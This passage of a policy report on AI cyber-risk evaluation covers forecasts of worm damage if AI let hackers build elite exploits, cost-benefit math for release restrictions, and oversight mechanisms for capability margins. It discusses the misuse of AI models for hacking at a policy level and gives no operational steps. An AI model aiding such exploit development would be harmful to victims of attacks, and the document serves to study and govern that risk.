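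Lukošiūtė and Swanda also point to a decade of research on images altered to fool AI systems. A founding paper in that field had more than 18,000 citations, but they found no documented case of criminals using its main technique to cause harm in a working system.

Their argument is a good reason not to treat a sevenfold error in horizon as a sevenfold increase in danger, but a weaker reason to ignore the error. They wrote before Anthropic caught a state-sponsored group using Claude for most of the tactical work in an espionage campaign, which showed that this kind of attacker does adopt AI. They also accept that attackers may find better set-ups than a benchmark's scaffold.

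Their criticism led others to estimate harm directly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each would make, the chance of success and the damage, then linked benchmark scores to those quantities. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts supplied other estimates.

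In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. The experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. This makes it difficult to set a margin, because a small token budget also cuts off attempts at hard tasks first. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue for limits on harm. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. A similar AI rule might link a benchmark score to an expected annual loss. Its predictions could then be shown wrong, for example if the forecast were ten times the usual damage and none appeared. But a score that underestimated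 an AI's ability would still lead to an underestimate of the loss.

### What a missed capability could cost

A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself from machine to machine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. Both used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency, and both appeared within two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti conclude that getting such "elite exploits" is the main technical obstacle for anyone who wants to build a destructive worm. An elite exploit runs code on a remote machine with high privileges, needs no action by the user and works against widely used software.

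A survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. They also had to assume that the models were open-weight and had no safeguards. The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. The table gives the median answers for 2026.

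| Estimate | Group | Without further AI progress | With the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage figures implausible, since past worms have cost on the order of $1 billion a year on average. They trust their own risk model more. It is based on attackers' ability, attackers' willingness and the damage from the first major worm, and it gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The survey's first question supports a similar figure, since an extra 10 to 29 percentage points of risk, multiplied by at least $10 billion, comes to at least $1 billion to $2.9 billion.

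If restricting a release costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, restriction is worthwhile when the chance that the model has the capability despite the low estimate exceeds *C/L*. Suppose the restriction costs $100 million (an invented figure) in lost sales and defensive work. With *L* between $1 billion and $10 billion, the break-even chance is between 1% and 10%. If the restriction prevented only half the damage, the break-even chance would be between 2% and 20%.

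By this reckoning, even a one-in-ten chance that a developer's test is wrong could be enough to justify a safety margin. But the developer bears most of *C*, while the victims of a worm bear nearly all of *L*, so a company that considers only its own costs and losses will choose too narrow a margin.

The survey covers one capability, and a model with a 14-hour horizon on AISI's tasks doesn't necessarily have it. The loss also shrinks if a rival has already made the capability public. GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, built full exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. That result doesn't show that a moderately skilled hacker could use GLM-5.3 to produce an elite exploit.

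The respondents may also have expected the capability too late. The median expert put it in 2031 or 2032, depending on which of the study's two summaries one uses, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030. Halstead and Righetti wrote after Mythos Preview that these dates "now appear conservative", and that they could not rule out an open-weight model of that level meeting their definition. If a model met it in 2026, the forecasters' error would be three years or more, compared with the 8 to 13 months caused by a capped token budget.

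### What wide margins take from defenders

*C* in that calculation can be large for network defenders. A model under strict safeguards refuses many legitimate requests, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that small organisations may lack the staff or resources to pass the vetting for special access. A wider margin puts more models that lack the dangerous ability under these restrictions.

The GovAI survey also compared release policies for a model with that capability. One policy kept the model proprietary, with refusals and protection against attempts to bypass them. Another gave vetted defenders unrestricted access for four months and then published the weights. In both groups, the median respondent thought each policy would lower the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release, but answers varied widely. Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough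 for defenders to find and fix so many flaws.

Patching data suggest how long a useful head start might be. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that owners of widely used software install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. They expect defenders to take longer, six to 12 months, to start benefiting from replacing old software with versions that developers have already checked with AI. They conclude that stronger models probably favour attackers in the short term, but that the later effect is unclear.

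A margin of three months would be long enough for most patching of known flaws, and one of 8 to 13 months would also allow much of the replacement of old software. But the margin only helps if defenders use it, which is harder if they don't have access to the model. This favours giving defenders access during the margin over holding the model back from everyone. An underestimate therefore harms defenders in two ways, by delaying their access and by shortening the time they have left.

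### Choosing a margin to fit the decision

Anyone who sets a margin after seeing the score can choose one that gives the answer they want. A developer keen to release can correctly call a 20-point gap comfortable. A rival, or a regulator who wants tighter rules, can just as correctly describe the same gap as 13 times the test budget, which a well-funded attacker could easily exceed. The break-even calculation is just as flexible, since a small change in the assumed cost of restriction can reverse the result.

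Anthropic has some protection against this. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. Ordinarily the chief executive and one other officer can approve it. The policy also provides for outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and who publish their disagreements. But a full external review is automatic only when a report both covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need. Otherwise, the policy requires an outside review, which may be private, only if the Trust requests one. Strong hacking ability alone would not trigger a review.

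An easier protection is to fix the margin before the test. The developer would publish the threshold, the unit, the size of the margin and the largest budget it intends to use, then report the result against them. CAISI did something similar when it chose its benchmarks in advance for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer could still try to pick a margin that favours it, but it would not yet know which margin would do so, and anyone could check afterwards whether it had kept to the published one.
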